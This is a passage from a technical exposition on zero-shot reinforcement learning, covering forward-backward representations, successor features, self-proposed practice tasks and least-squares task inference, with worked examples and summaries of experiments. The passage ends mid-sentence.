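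With a single reward and exact predictions, this alternation is called policy iteration, and it always ends at an optimal policy in a finite environment. An FB agent does it for all values of $z$ at once with shared networks, so an update for one reward can make the predictions for another less accurate. Every exact solution is optimal, but Touati and Ollivier don't prove that training reaches one.

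Sudden changes in the best policy make the task harder. Let x be worth 1, z be worth 0 and y be worth $v$. When $v$ passes about 0.93, the best action behind the door changes from A to D. The discounted probability of ending in x after going through the door then drops abruptly from 0.89 to 0.49, although the best return changes smoothly. A network whose output varies smoothly with $z$ can only approximate this jump. Close to the switch, the approximation reduces the return only slightly, because A and D earn nearly the same.

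One-step FB, another method that Di Ventura and colleagues discuss, avoids this circularity by learning only the successor measure of the policy that produced the data. Given a reward, the agent chooses the action that would be best if it followed that policy afterwards. This makes learning easier, but the resulting policy may not be optimal. If the policy that produced the data chose evenly among the four actions behind the door, the method values going through the door at only 0.74, so the agent chooses A instead.

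Di Ventura and colleagues argue that any method that returns an optimal policy instantly has to connect policies with rewards during training. They call such training "pseudo reward-free" because each $z$ stands for an invented reward, which is $B\cdot z$ once $B$ is normalised. The agent trains on many of these invented rewards but has no information about the designer's later reward.

### What the experiments found

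Touati and Ollivier tested FB in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, with three random seeds each. In the game, $F$ received the screen and $B$ only the player's position, and the agent had to reach any of 148 positions without being caught. With a large enough $d$, up to about 100, FB matched a standard agent trained to reach goals, and it learned faster in the game. FB also reached goals while avoiding forbidden places chosen after training, and went to the nearer of two goals. Touati and Ollivier show example paths for these combined tasks but no success rates.

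Touati and colleagues later tested FB on 13 tasks with three datasets. Across all three, FB averaged 81% of TD3's score, while the best successor features, Laplacian eigenfunctions, averaged 74%. Other features beat FB on several tasks, but FB was more consistent. On one dataset, a four-legged robot jumped better even with features from an untrained random network (a score of 784) than with FB (649). All of the environments were deterministic, so the results don't show how well FB learns when the same action can lead to different outcomes.

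### Compared with a world model and a planner

An agent could instead learn a world model, which predicts the next state for each state and action, and plan with it once it is given the reward. Jin and colleagues' agent does this in finite environments.

| Method | What the agent learns | Work when the reward arrives | Optimal, if learned exactly, for |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | The next state | Planning | Any reward, with an exact planner |
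| Universal successor features | Future feature totals for every $z$ | A regression to find $z$ | Weighted sums of the features |
| FB representation | Future time in each state for every $z$ | An average to find $z$ | Any bounded reward |

A world model has much less to learn, because the next state after a given action doesn't depend on the policy or the reward. In the four-room maze with 104 cells, the model is a list of 416 next cells. With $\gamma=0.95$, a planner that updates the value of each action 90 times, or about 37,000 simple updates in total, gets every value to within 1% of the largest possible return. An FB agent with $d=50$ needs about 5,200 multiplications to compute $z$ and 200 for each move. Both methods take a fraction of a second, so FB isn't worth the training here.

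The difference matters more for a robot, whose states a planner can't list. Suppose the planner compares 500 sequences of 20 actions before each move. It then calls its model 10,000 times per move, yet with $\gamma=0.98$, two thirds of the discount weight lies beyond the twentieth step. Looking further ahead is difficult because errors in the predicted states accumulate. An FB agent needs only one pass through its policy network per move, and its predictions already include the distant future. But it learned those predictions partly from its own earlier predictions, so errors can build up during training instead.

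The case for FB over planning rests more on this reasoning than on measurements, since Touati and colleagues compared FB with TD3 and successor features but not with a planner. A designer can check a world model by comparing its predicted next states with recorded ones, which is much easier than estimating $\varepsilon$. A planner can also use extra time to search for a better plan, including behaviour the agent never practised. An FB agent can only select from the policies already in its network, so if the policy for a reward is poor, the network needs further training.

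## What a representation of limited size leaves out

Touati and Ollivier's theorem guarantees an optimal policy for every bounded reward, but only if $F$ and $B$ reproduce the successor measure exactly. In the experiments described so far, $F$ and $B$ mostly returned 50 or 100 numbers. An exact representation needs far more, except in tiny environments.

### The rank condition

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, calculate how many numbers are necessary. Let $n$ be the number of state-action pairs. For a fixed policy, the successor measure is an $n \times n$ table that converts $n$ rewards into $n$ returns. The conversion loses no information, because the Bellman equation recovers the reward from the returns:

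$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

The table therefore has rank $n$. An FB representation compresses the reward into the $d$ entries of $z_r$ and computes all returns from those, so it can't reproduce the table if $d$ is below $n$. Touati and Ollivier had already shown that $d = n$ is enough. The four-room maze has 104 cells and four actions, so $z_r$ needs 416 entries. In an environment with continuous states, it needs infinitely many.

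An agent needs slightly fewer numbers if it only has to choose the best actions. Suppose a reward $r$ has the code $z_r = 0$. Then $-r$ has the same code, so the agent follows the same policy for both. That policy can be optimal for both from every state only if all policies have the same expected return under $r$ from any given state. Such rewards have the form $V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ for some function $V$ of the state, so they span as many dimensions as there are states. The agent can ignore those dimensions without choosing worse actions, which leaves 312 numbers in the maze.

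### Arbitrary errors and the earlier theorem

If $d < n$, some nonzero reward has the code 0. The network then predicts a best return of $F \cdot 0 = 0$ in every state. Multiplying this reward by a thousand leaves the code at 0 but makes the true returns a thousand times larger. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the error in these predictions can be arbitrarily large.

The error in predicted return grows without limit only because the reward does, and a large error does not necessarily mean large regret. If the ignored reward is constant, for example, the prediction may be far off, but every policy is optimal and so has zero regret.

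It also doesn't contradict the 2021 theorem, whose bound on regret, $3\varepsilon\|r\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, grows with the reward too. But the rank argument shows that this bound is little use for small $d$. If the ignored reward is scaled so that its largest absolute value is 1, then by the Bellman equation some true return is at least $1/(1+\gamma)$ in absolute value, which is more than a half, while the network predicts 0. To be that wrong, the network must misplace more than half a time step, so $\varepsilon > 1/2$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound then exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible regret. In a finite environment, the general bound therefore guarantees nothing for such rewards unless $d$ is at least $n$. Touati and Ollivier's version for rewards that change gradually can still be useful, because the ignored rewards may change abruptly.

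### Avoiding z with a single feature

Suppose an agent prepares for the four lotteries with one feature, "x minus y", so $B$ is 1 for x, −1 for y and 0 for z. If each outcome makes up a third of the data, the code for "avoid z" is

$$\tfrac13(1)(1) + \tfrac13(1)(-1) + \tfrac13(0)(0) = 0.$$

The agent predicts a return of 0 for all four actions, so its policy is undetermined. It may pick C, which ends in z 90% of the time.

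No rule for breaking ties can fix this, because the opposite task, "reach z", also has the code 0. The best actions for the two tasks, D and C, earn 0.98 and 0.90, which add up to 1.88. But any single action's returns on the two tasks add up to 1, so the agent's regrets on them add up to 0.88, whatever it does.

A sample seldom contains exactly as many x's as y's, so the estimated code for "avoid z" is rarely exactly 0. Standard FB software rescales every code to the same length, so even a tiny surplus of x produces the same code as "prefer x to y". The agent then plays A and ends in z only 5% of the time, but this depends on a chance imbalance in the sample. A second feature, such as "x plus y minus 2z", removes the problem completely, because only the differences between the three outcomes' rewards matter here.

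### Two features for a hundred goals

Two features can sometimes achieve much more, as the sine and cosine do on the ring of 100 places. Touati and colleagues use this example to show how much the choice of features matters, because these two let the agent reach any place, while the obvious choice requires one feature per goal. If the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, regression replaces it with a multiple of the cosine of the angle between the agent and the goal. Almost every value is wrong, but the reward still peaks at the goal and falls off evenly on both sides, so the agent takes the shorter way round. On a three-dimensional grid that wraps around at the edges, with 100 positions along each side, six features are enough for a million goals.

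The same two features fail when there are two goals. If the goals are on opposite sides of the ring, the cosines cancel and the code is 0, as it is for "avoid z". If the goals are at places 0 and 25, the projected reward peaks halfway between them, so the agent settles around places 12 and 13 and gets no reward. The number of features an agent needs depends on the family of tasks as well as the environment.

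An FB agent learns its features, but as Touati and colleagues point out, its policies at finite $d$ are still exactly optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the entries of $B$. Touati and Ollivier expect a small $d$ to preserve long-range patterns and blur local detail. In their grid maze, an agent with $d = 25$ often stopped right next to its goal, and the blurring was much less visible with $d = 75$.

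### Choosing what to keep

Laplacian eigenfunctions change as little as possible from one step to the next, so they preserve long-range patterns. On the ring, they include the sine and cosine. They did well in Touati and colleagues' tests, but nobody had shown that they were the right features to keep.

*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) derives the features that give the highest expected return for three classes of task: a random reward in every state, a single random goal, and several goals with random positive or negative weights. The best features are the same for all three.

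The derivation assumes a large penalty for departing from a reference policy, typically the one that produced the data. The penalty is a constant $T$ times the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, and the result holds up to an error of order $1/T^2$. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the reference policy's average in that state. With this penalty, the agent can shift its probabilities only slightly towards actions with positive advantages. Ollivier shows that the return lost to imperfect features is proportional to the average squared error in the advantages. The best features are therefore the rewards whose advantages are largest relative to the size of the reward itself, which are the rewards for which the choice of action matters most.

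We can apply this criterion to the lotteries if the agent repeats the choice and the reference policy plays all four actions equally often. The choice of action then explains 73% of the variance of the reward for avoiding z and 48% for "x minus y". A designer who could keep only one feature should keep "avoid z". The agent then could not distinguish x from y, and if only x were rewarded, it would play D and earn 0.49 instead of 0.90.

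In deterministic environments with a discount factor near 1, Ollivier's features depend on where the agent goes in the long run, while Laplacian eigenfunctions depend on single steps. The two are the same if the reference process looks the same forwards and backwards in time, as a random walk on the ring does. Ollivier suggests that this similarity may explain why Laplacian and FB features did best in experiments. The theory provides little information about tasks that require behaviour very different from the data, and it doesn't include an algorithm for learning the features.

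### The assumption behind linear projection

The direct loss described earlier, which maximises expected return over a reward prior, needs no such penalty. Ollivier uses it to find the best policy for each code. Since many rewards share a code, this is the policy that is optimal for their average.

Successor features instead use the projected reward $\phi(s)\cdot z$. Ollivier proves that this equals the average under a white-noise prior, in which each state's reward is an independent normal variable with mean zero. An agent that uses linear projection therefore behaves as if the reward in one state gave no information about the reward in any other.

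In the lotteries, an agent with the single feature "x minus y" assigns the code 0 to every reward that values x and y equally. Under white noise, z is worse than x and y as often as it is better, so these rewards average to zero and all actions tie. If the designer instead knows that z is usually worse, then with the same feature the average is a version of "avoid z", and the agent should play D.

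The prior also matters in the maze, where successor features built on the coordinates $x$ and $y$ couldn't make the agent stop at a goal in the middle. Ollivier observes that if every task is to reach a single goal, the goal's coordinates fully identify the task. An agent could therefore learn to reach any goal by training each code's policy on the matching goal.

Ollivier derives training losses for several priors over rewards, including one in which successive states have similar rewards and one with a few randomly weighted goals. The losses can be mixed, so a designer who is unsure which prior to use can train one set of features for several. With a white-noise prior, the loss differs from that of VISR, a 2019 method that combines mutual-information skills with successor features, only in how the features and codes are scaled, although VISR wasn't designed to maximise expected return.

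A representation can do well on average and still fail on a particular reward. If the three outcomes are equally common in the data, no single feature for the lotteries does better on average under the white-noise loss than "x minus y", which ties with "x minus z" and "y minus z". But "x minus y" can't represent "avoid z" at all.

### Learning features by prediction

Features can also be learned by predicting what happens next, which is a simpler task. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, train an encoder to turn states into feature vectors and a second network to predict the next few vectors from the current one and the actions taken. This training uses only recorded actions, so it never requires estimating the value of an action missing from the data.

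The encoder could make prediction perfect by giving every state the same features. A common safeguard is to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Jajoo and colleagues found that this prevented total collapse, but the features of different states still became more alike during training, which shrinks the range of rewards the features can express. They therefore added a penalty that keeps the features uncorrelated and equally variable. Even a weight of 0.01 on this penalty prevented the partial collapse.

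With the penalty, the method matched or beat more complex ones in their tests, and it still worked on some datasets with poor coverage where the others failed. Touati and colleagues had tried latent prediction without the penalty and found it unreliable. The penalty makes the features different from one another, but it doesn't ensure that they suit the later rewards. The maze coordinates, for example, can be uncorrelated and easy to predict but still not suit a later reward.

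### Does training find the solution at full size?

Even if $d$ is large enough, training may not find the exact representation. When an agent evaluates a fixed policy, each exact update shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of $\gamma$, which guarantees convergence. Zheng and colleagues show that FB updates lack this property. Rotating $F$ and $B$ together leaves the predictions $F \cdot B$ unchanged but changes $F \cdot z$, and so may change the policy. Two representations with identical predictions can therefore give different predictions after one update. This rules out the usual proof of convergence, but whether FB training converges is still an open question.

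Another convergence test used an environment with three states and three actions, and a representation with the full nine dimensions. The successor measure of the current policy was computed exactly at every step, so missing data could not cause errors. After 100,000 steps, the squared errors in the 81 predicted ratios still added up to about 0.04. This corresponds to a typical error of roughly 0.02 per ratio, where the average ratio is 1, so the representation was inexact but not useless. Errors also remained with other learning rates and in a five-state environment.

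Another test doesn't require knowing the best policy. Multiplying a reward by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, and the best return changes by the same multiple plus a known amount. An exact FB representation must reproduce this change. In the experiment, the squared error on this test settled at about $10^{-4}$.

That error is weaker evidence of failed convergence than it seems. During training, the agent chose actions at random with a preference for better ones, and multiplying the reward makes such an agent less random. Even a perfectly trained agent would therefore not pass the test exactly. But changing the amount of randomness didn't remove the error. In software that rescales $z$, multiplying the reward has no effect, so only adding a constant is a real test.

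### One-step FB and its price

Zheng and colleagues' alternative is one-step FB, which learns only the successor measure of the policy that produced the data. It takes two changes to the training loop: $F$ no longer receives $z$, and the next action in the loss comes from the data instead of from $\pi_z$.

The claim of errors $10^5$ times smaller comes from the three-state environment, where all errors fell to $10^{-7}$ or less within 40,000 steps. But one-step FB had to fit only a single fixed table, while FB had to fit a different table for every $z$. One-step FB also passes the reward-change test almost automatically, because its predictions are linear in $z$.

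Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods in ten benchmark domains, including two with camera images. One-step FB scored higher in eight, with the largest gain on the four-legged robot (645 compared with 246). It scored slightly lower on the walker (379 compared with 400) and in a maze with random teleports. The paper's abstract gives the average gain as 24%, and its main text gives it as a factor of 1.4. The ratio of One-step FB's score to the other method's averages 1.43 across the ten domains, or 1.30 without the four-legged robot.

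Some of this gain may reflect a weak FB baseline. In the BREEZE experiments, ordinary FB scored 671 on the four-legged robot with data from the same exploration method, though that figure used the best score from each run. Zheng and colleagues also tuned both methods separately for each domain, and a designer who doesn't yet know the reward can't use test scores to do that.

As the door example showed, one-step FB doesn't guarantee an optimal policy, even with unlimited size and perfect training. With exact predictions, its policy is still never worse than the one that produced the data. The rank condition also applies to one-step FB, since the table for one policy already has rank $n$. In practice, raising $d$ didn't consistently improve its scores.

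### Objectives that no reward expresses

Even an exact FB representation covers only objectives that are linear in occupancy, including any expected total reward. It does not cover nonlinear goals, such as exploring as evenly as possible or matching how often a demonstrator visits each state.

*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one state and two actions. The agent has to choose each action half the time to maximise the entropy of its occupancy. FB may return only deterministic policies, whose occupancies have zero entropy here. In the lotteries, D gives the highest outcome entropy of any single action, 0.78 nats, but a random choice among A, B and C reaches the maximum of 1.10 nats.

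The Soft FB method adds a bonus for random behaviour at each step. The length of $z$ sets the weight of the reward relative to the bonus. At $z = 0$ the agent acts uniformly at random, and as $z$ grows the policy becomes nearly deterministic. In the lotteries, with a bonus equal to the policy's entropy in nats, a reward of about 0.51 for ending in outcome z makes the agent play C 34% of the time and each other action about 22%, which makes all three outcomes equally likely.

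Bagatella and colleagues prove that for any differentiable function of occupancy, some $z$ gives a policy as close to optimal as we like. The theorem again requires an exact representation, and it doesn't identify that $z$. The agent has to try many values, predict the occupancy for each and compare the results, instead of getting its policy from a single average. In their experiments, this search solved several tasks that ordinary FB can't express.

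## Choosing the rewards to practise on

An FB agent practises on invented rewards, one for each vector $z$ it draws. A network of limited size becomes more accurate on the kinds of reward it is often trained on, so the rule for drawing $z$ is a guess about what the designer will want later. Skill learning involves a similar guess, because every skill has its own temporary reward.

### Practising adaptation

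An agent doesn't need a finished policy for every reward if it can adapt quickly once it is given one. In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent practises adapting on a long series of tasks, with a few episodes on each to work out from the rewards what the task is. One common method, RL², gives the agent a network whose memory carries over from one episode of a task to the next. Another, MAML, searches for starting weights from which a few steps of ordinary training produce a good policy. Both need many practice tasks, which people usually write by hand.

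Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, had the agent propose the tasks instead:

1. The agent learns skills with DIAYN. It then discards the skills and keeps only the network $q(z \mid s)$ that guesses which skill is running.
2. It draws a label $z$ at random and uses $\log q(z \mid s)$ as the reward for a practice task. MAML trains on many such tasks.
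3. When the real reward arrives, the agent trains on it in the ordinary way, starting from MAML's weights.

### What the optimality claim covers

Gupta and colleagues argue that tasks proposed in this way can minimise worst-case regret. They begin with tasks in which the agent has to end the episode in one goal state. The agent follows an exploring policy until it finds the goal, and afterwards returns there every time. If the policy ends in state $s$ with probability $\rho(s)$, finding a goal at $s$ takes $1/\rho(s)$ episodes on average. For goals with distribution $p$, the average is

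$$\sum_s \frac{p(s)}{\rho(s)},$$

which is smallest when $\rho(s)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p(s)}$. If one goal comes up 80% of the time and another 20%, the agent should try the first goal two thirds of the time, and it then needs 1.8 episodes on average. Trying both equally often takes 2, and so does matching the 80:20 split.

If $p$ is unknown, the worst case is the goal that the agent tries least often, so the agent should end in every state equally often. Suppose that for each state, some skill always ends there. The mutual information between skill labels and final states is then highest when the skills cover all final states evenly, so drawing a skill at random makes every goal equally likely. Meta-learning on these tasks produces an agent that ends in every state equally often.

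The proof requires deterministic transitions, and it compares only learners that forget their failed attempts. MAML is one of these, because its weights don't change until it receives a reward. With 100 goals, the best such learner takes 100 episodes on average to find the right one, while an agent that remembers which goals it has ruled out takes about 50.

To cover other rewards, Gupta and colleagues consider tasks that give a reward only if the agent reproduces one exact trajectory. Every reward on states and actions has a best trajectory from a given start, so an agent that can find any trajectory can handle any such reward. But with four actions and ten steps there are about a million trajectories, and an agent that tries them all equally often is acting at random. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is loose and that rewards received along the way can make another strategy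 better. The theorem is therefore a weak argument for using the recipe with ordinary rewards, and the case for doing so depends on experiments.

### Experiments with self-made tasks

Gupta and colleagues tested their agent on a point moving in a plane, a cheetah that had to run at given speeds and a four-legged ant that had to reach given positions. It learned new tasks faster than agents that started from scratch, from a DIAYN skill or from a policy trained to seek novelty. It matched an agent that had practised on handwritten tasks in the point and cheetah tests, but did worse than that agent in the ant test.

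Many of the proposed tasks amounted to jumping or falling over, which no test task required. Gupta and colleagues also replaced DIAYN's network with an untrained random one, and practising on the resulting arbitrary rewards still sped up learning for the point and the ant. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from practising in the environment, whatever the tasks are.

This recipe fixes the tasks before meta-learning starts. Jabri, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, let the tasks change as the agent improves. Their agent sees only camera images. It sorts its recorded trajectories into 16 clusters, turns each cluster into a task, practises these tasks with RL², and then sorts again with the new trajectories included. The reward for cluster $z$ is

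$$r_z(s) = \lambda \log q(s \mid z) - \log q(s),$$

where $q$ is a model of how often the agent visits each state. With $\lambda = 1$ this is the usual skill reward, and a smaller $\lambda$ encourages more exploration.

The agent was tested on reaching a particular object in a simulated room with five objects. After four episodes, or 200 steps, it succeeded up to 71% of the time if the objects stayed in place, and up to 59% if the room contained new objects in random positions. An agent that started from scratch needed over a hundred times as many steps to do as well on a single object. When Jabri and colleagues let a DIAYN-style network propose the tasks instead, the tasks became too similar and the results got worse.

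Most of the training had moved into pretraining, which took about a million episodes, compared with about 400,000 for practising on the real task distribution. The method also wasn't entirely reward-free, because Jabri and colleagues chose which models to test based on their scores on ten other tasks of the same kind.

In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Pappalardo (2026) chooses practice goals by difficulty. A second policy searches for goals that the agent still misses after several episodes of practice, and the agent trains on those of intermediate difficulty. This method worked better than DIAYN pretraining in grid worlds with new goals, rules and layouts. The designer still has to decide which states count as the same goal, such as all those with the same number of each object. Pappalardo acknowledges that this choice affects how well the agent generalises.

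### The tasks that skills imply

As we saw earlier, the reward for skill $z$, $\log p(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$, equals $\log\big(d_z(s)/\bar d(s)\big)$. It is positive in states that the skill visits more often than average. In the lotteries, the skills A, B and C therefore give three practice tasks:

| Task | Reward in x | Reward in y | Reward in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A | +0.993 | −1.897 | −1.897 |
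| Skill B | −1.897 | +0.993 | −1.897 |
| Skill C | −1.897 | −1.897 | +0.993 |
| "Avoid z" (real task) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each practice task rewards one outcome and penalises the other two equally, so none of them rewards merely avoiding z. D isn't the best action for any of them. Changing Jabri's $\lambda$ doesn't help, because skill A's reward is still the same for y and z. Pappalardo's method could include the task of avoiding z, but only if the designer counted x and y as the same goal.

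These three rewards are also the worst cases in the minimax theorem for skill learning, but only because their best policies are furthest from the agent's starting point. That doesn't make them good preparation for every task. A designer who wants to avoid z doesn't care how far the agent has to move. Eysenbach and colleagues also point out that meta-learning usually aims at good average performance, whereas their theorem is about the worst case. The average depends on how often each task comes up, and we can't infer that from the worst cases.

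### Drawing task vectors at random

Zero-shot methods can invent rewards without learning skills first. For FB, Touati and colleagues choose half of the vectors in random directions and half for reaching recorded states. This rule has become a convention. Jeen uses it, as does *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025). A random direction is equivalent to independent Gaussian weights on the features, rescaled to a fixed length. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note that researchers who sample from states implicitly assume that the later tasks will be about reaching a particular state.

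In the lotteries, if all outcomes are equally common in the data and the features are normalised, D is the best action for about 1.9% of random directions. It is never best for reaching a single outcome. About one practice task in a hundred therefore requires D, or about ten in a batch of 1,024, whereas none do when practising on the skills' own rewards.

### Taking task vectors from behaviour

Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that random directions waste most of the training. Let $\psi^\pi$ be the successor features of a whole policy, and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix over all policies. The return on task $z$ is $\psi^\pi \cdot z$, so its variance over policies is $z^\top \Sigma z$. Averaged over random vectors of length 1, this is

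$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[z^\top \Sigma z\big] = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma).$$

If each added feature contributes less and less variance, the average goes to zero as $d$ grows. All policies then earn almost the same return, and training noise can hide which ones are better.

This doesn't quite prove that learning gets harder, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged. Touati and colleagues also use vectors of length $\sqrt d$, which cancels the factor $1/d$ exactly. The argument is more convincing if it is about the vector's direction. Suppose policies differ along only ten directions in feature space. A random vector then has, on average, a fifth of its squared length in those directions when $d = 50$, but only 1% when $d = 1{,}000$, so most of the reward depends on features whose totals no policy can change.

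Bendib and colleagues instead take 10,000 random stretches from the recorded trajectories and add up the discounted features along each one. They rescale each total to length 1, which yields the task vector that gives the stretch its highest return. They then fit a mixture of Gaussians to these vectors and draw the practice tasks from the mixture.

On exploratory data for three simulated bodies, this raised scores by 20% on average compared with random directions, and it did better in 13 of 15 comparisons. When $d$ reached 750 or more, agents trained on random directions almost completely failed with the cheetah and the walker, while agents trained on the new vectors still did fairly well. Bendib and colleagues also compared several ways of drawing the vectors:

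| Source of practice vectors | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 464 | 560 | 634 |
| Whole trajectories | 482 | 488 | 421 |
| Parts of trajectories | 512 | 579 | 678 |
| Gaussian mixture fitted to the parts | 579 | 611 | 704 |

Whole trajectories worked badly for the quadruped because it rarely recovers from a fall, so its recorded data mostly shows failure. For the cheetah and the walker, more than half of the total gain came from fitting the mixture, so it helps to practise on tasks between the recorded behaviours as well as on the behaviours themselves.

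The 20% figure may overstate the advantage over common practice. Bendib and colleagues say their baseline uses purely random directions, but the usual rule already takes half of its vectors from the data. The test tasks (standing, walking, running, jumping and flipping) are also likely to appear in some form in exploratory data.

Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that their method may neglect behaviour that is possible but rare in the data. The lotteries show a related problem. Every recorded episode ends in a single outcome, so every extracted vector rewards only one of x, y and z. The few random tasks that required D disappear, unless the fitted mixture happens to include vectors about halfway between x and y.

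### Adding rewards that people have written

A designer who can write only some of the rewards may not want to rely on invented ones alone. Grigsby and colleagues compared practising on written rewards with practising on invented ones in a grid world. Ordinary meta-learning needed many practice rewards before it could handle new ones. Zero-shot agents adapted to new rewards without practising on any written ones, but failed when the grid's layout varied.

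Their method, MetaBFM, trains one policy for both. It adds a network that infers the current environment's dynamics from recent experience, and the policy maximises

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q_z + \alpha\,Q_R.$$

$Q_z$ is the zero-shot prediction of return for the vector $z$. $Q_R$ predicts a weighted sum of a written reward (weight $\beta$) and an exploration bonus (weight $1-\beta$). The agent practises with many values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the designer sets them at test time. With $\alpha = 0$, the agent estimates $z$ from the rewards it has received so far and follows the matching policy. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, it behaves like an ordinary meta-learner.

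In one experiment, the agent trained on 10,000 random variants of the walker's body, and the only reward written for training was for walking. Ordinary meta-learning did well on walking but failed to respond to rewards for walking backwards, crouching and walking in a crouch. MetaBFM matched it on walking. MetaBFM had practised with two episodes per task, but in zero-shot mode it kept improving on the three new tasks long after that point.

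With a robot arm and 45 written tasks, MetaBFM again matched ordinary meta-learning on the practice tasks. It failed in both modes on five held-out manipulation tasks. Grigsby and colleagues then added a simpler reward, for reaching a hidden target, to all 50 environments. Zero-shot mode kept improving on this reward, while the mode that follows written rewards stayed near chance. Invented rewards thus helped with new objectives made up of familiar movements, but not with new manipulation skills.

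Grigsby and colleagues estimated practice vectors from reward-labelled trajectories to match the written rewards. When they practised on these vectors, the features predicted rewards better, but the effect on the policies was mixed.

### How a mismatch shows itself

Suppose an agent with a memory gets several attempts at each of the three lottery tasks and has learned to do as well as possible on them. Its best first move is C. If z turns out not to be the target, the target must be x or y. The best next move is then D, which ends in one of those two 98% of the time.

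Now the designer gives this agent the task "avoid z", with rewards on the same scale as in practice. The first attempt ends in z 90% of the time. The agent then switches to D, the best action for this task. But when D ends in x and earns a reward, the agent infers that the task is to reach x and switches to A. Its expected return rises from about 0.10 to 0.98, then falls to about 0.95. The agent seems to the designer to adapt quickly, but it has settled on an action with two and a half times the necessary risk of ending in z.

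Jabri and colleagues saw something similar in the room with five objects. The test reward increased as the agent got closer to the target, and sometimes the agent identified the right object but stopped in front of it, collecting the reward for being near. They attribute this to the difference between the practice tasks and the test tasks. Further training on the test reward still took fewer samples than starting from scratch.

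A mismatch can also show up as a lack of progress over repeated attempts, as it did for ordinary meta-learning on the walker's new tasks. A designer can't detect a mismatch from the score on the practice tasks, since the lottery agent scores as high as possible on its own tasks. Jabri and colleagues warn that improvement on the practice tasks may not come with improvement on the real ones, so a designer needs at least a few real rewards to decide when to stop training.

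## Giving the agent its reward and testing the result

After pretraining, the designer has to tell the agent what to do. With universal successor features or an FB representation, this means turning the reward into a vector $z$, a step called task inference. The pretrained network, which recent papers call a behavioural foundation model, stays fixed, and the agent follows $\pi_z$.

### From a reward to a task vector

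If the designer has a formula for the reward, the agent can apply it to recorded states. If the task is to reach a known state $s$, an FB agent needs no rewards, because $z$ is $B(s)$. Otherwise, someone has to score a sample of states. Touati and colleagues call this case few-shot because the agent needs examples, although it still does no planning.

With a formula or a sample, the usual procedure is least squares. The agent takes recorded states $s_i$ with rewards $r_i$, computes their features $\phi(s_i)$, and finds the weighted sum of features that comes closest to the rewards:

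$$z_r = \arg\min_z \sum_i \big(r_i - \phi(s_i)\cdot z\big)^2 = \Big(\sum_i \phi(s_i)\phi(s_i)^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_i \phi(s_i)\,r_i.$$

It then rescales $z_r$ to the length used in training. The FB rule, which averages reward times $B$, is the same calculation with $(\mathbb{E}[BB^\top])^{-1}B$ as the features.

If the reward were exactly linear in 50 features, reward labels for 50 well-chosen states would determine $z$. Real rewards rarely are, so experimenters use many more. Touati and colleagues used 10,000 labels per task, and Zheng and colleagues used 100,000. A computer can label that many states in seconds by applying a formula, but a person who needs five seconds per state would take about 14 hours to label 10,000. Even 10,000 labels may be too few if success is rare. If one recorded state in 10,000 earns a reward, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no rewarded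 states, which would make every label zero and therefore $z$ zero too.

### Why the best fit can give the wrong policy

The two features "x minus y" and "x plus y minus 2z" are enough to represent every task in the lotteries, but least squares can still choose the wrong action with them. Suppose x makes up 10% of the data and y and z 45% each, and the task is "avoid z", with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Both rows below are weighted sums of the two features:

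| Fitted reward | x | y | z | Mean squared error | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | −0.38 | 0.69 | −0.31 | 0.28 | B |
| True reward minus 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0.44 | D |

Any weighted sum of these features sums to zero over the three outcomes, but the true rewards sum to 2, so the fit can't be exact. Error on the rare outcome x adds least to the total error, so the error falls there, and x ends up with a lower fitted reward than z. If the designer subtracts 2/3 from every reward first, the fit is exact and the agent plays D. The problem also occurs outside toy examples. *TD-JEPA* (2025) reports that adding 1 to every reward before task inference significantly improved its agents' scores.

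Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, prove a bound that separates two sources of regret. Let $\hat r$ be the fitted reward, and let $M_r$ and $M_{\hat r}$ be the discounted time that the best policies for $r$ and $\hat r$ spend in each state. The regret is $(M_r - M_{\hat r})\cdot r$. Since $M_{\hat r}$ is best for $\hat r$, we also know that $(M_r - M_{\hat r})\cdot \hat r \le 0$. Subtracting this from the regret gives

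$$\text{regret} \le (M_r - M_{\hat r})\cdot(r-\hat r) \le \|M_r - M_{\hat r}\|_1\,\|r-\hat r\|_\infty.$$

The amounts of time two policies spend in each state differ by at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ in total, which gives the bound that Di Ventura and colleagues derived for rewards outside the features. But the regret is also zero if both policies spend the same amount of time in each state, however bad the fit. Least squares doesn't take this into account, and it minimises the average squared error, whereas the bound depends on the largest error.

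The agent doesn't know where the best policy would go, so Tu and colleagues use a rule of thumb, that good policies spend their time in high-reward states. Their method, BLS, sorts the labelled states into a high-reward set $G$ and the rest, $N$. Starting from the least-squares vector $z_0$, it takes gradient steps to reduce

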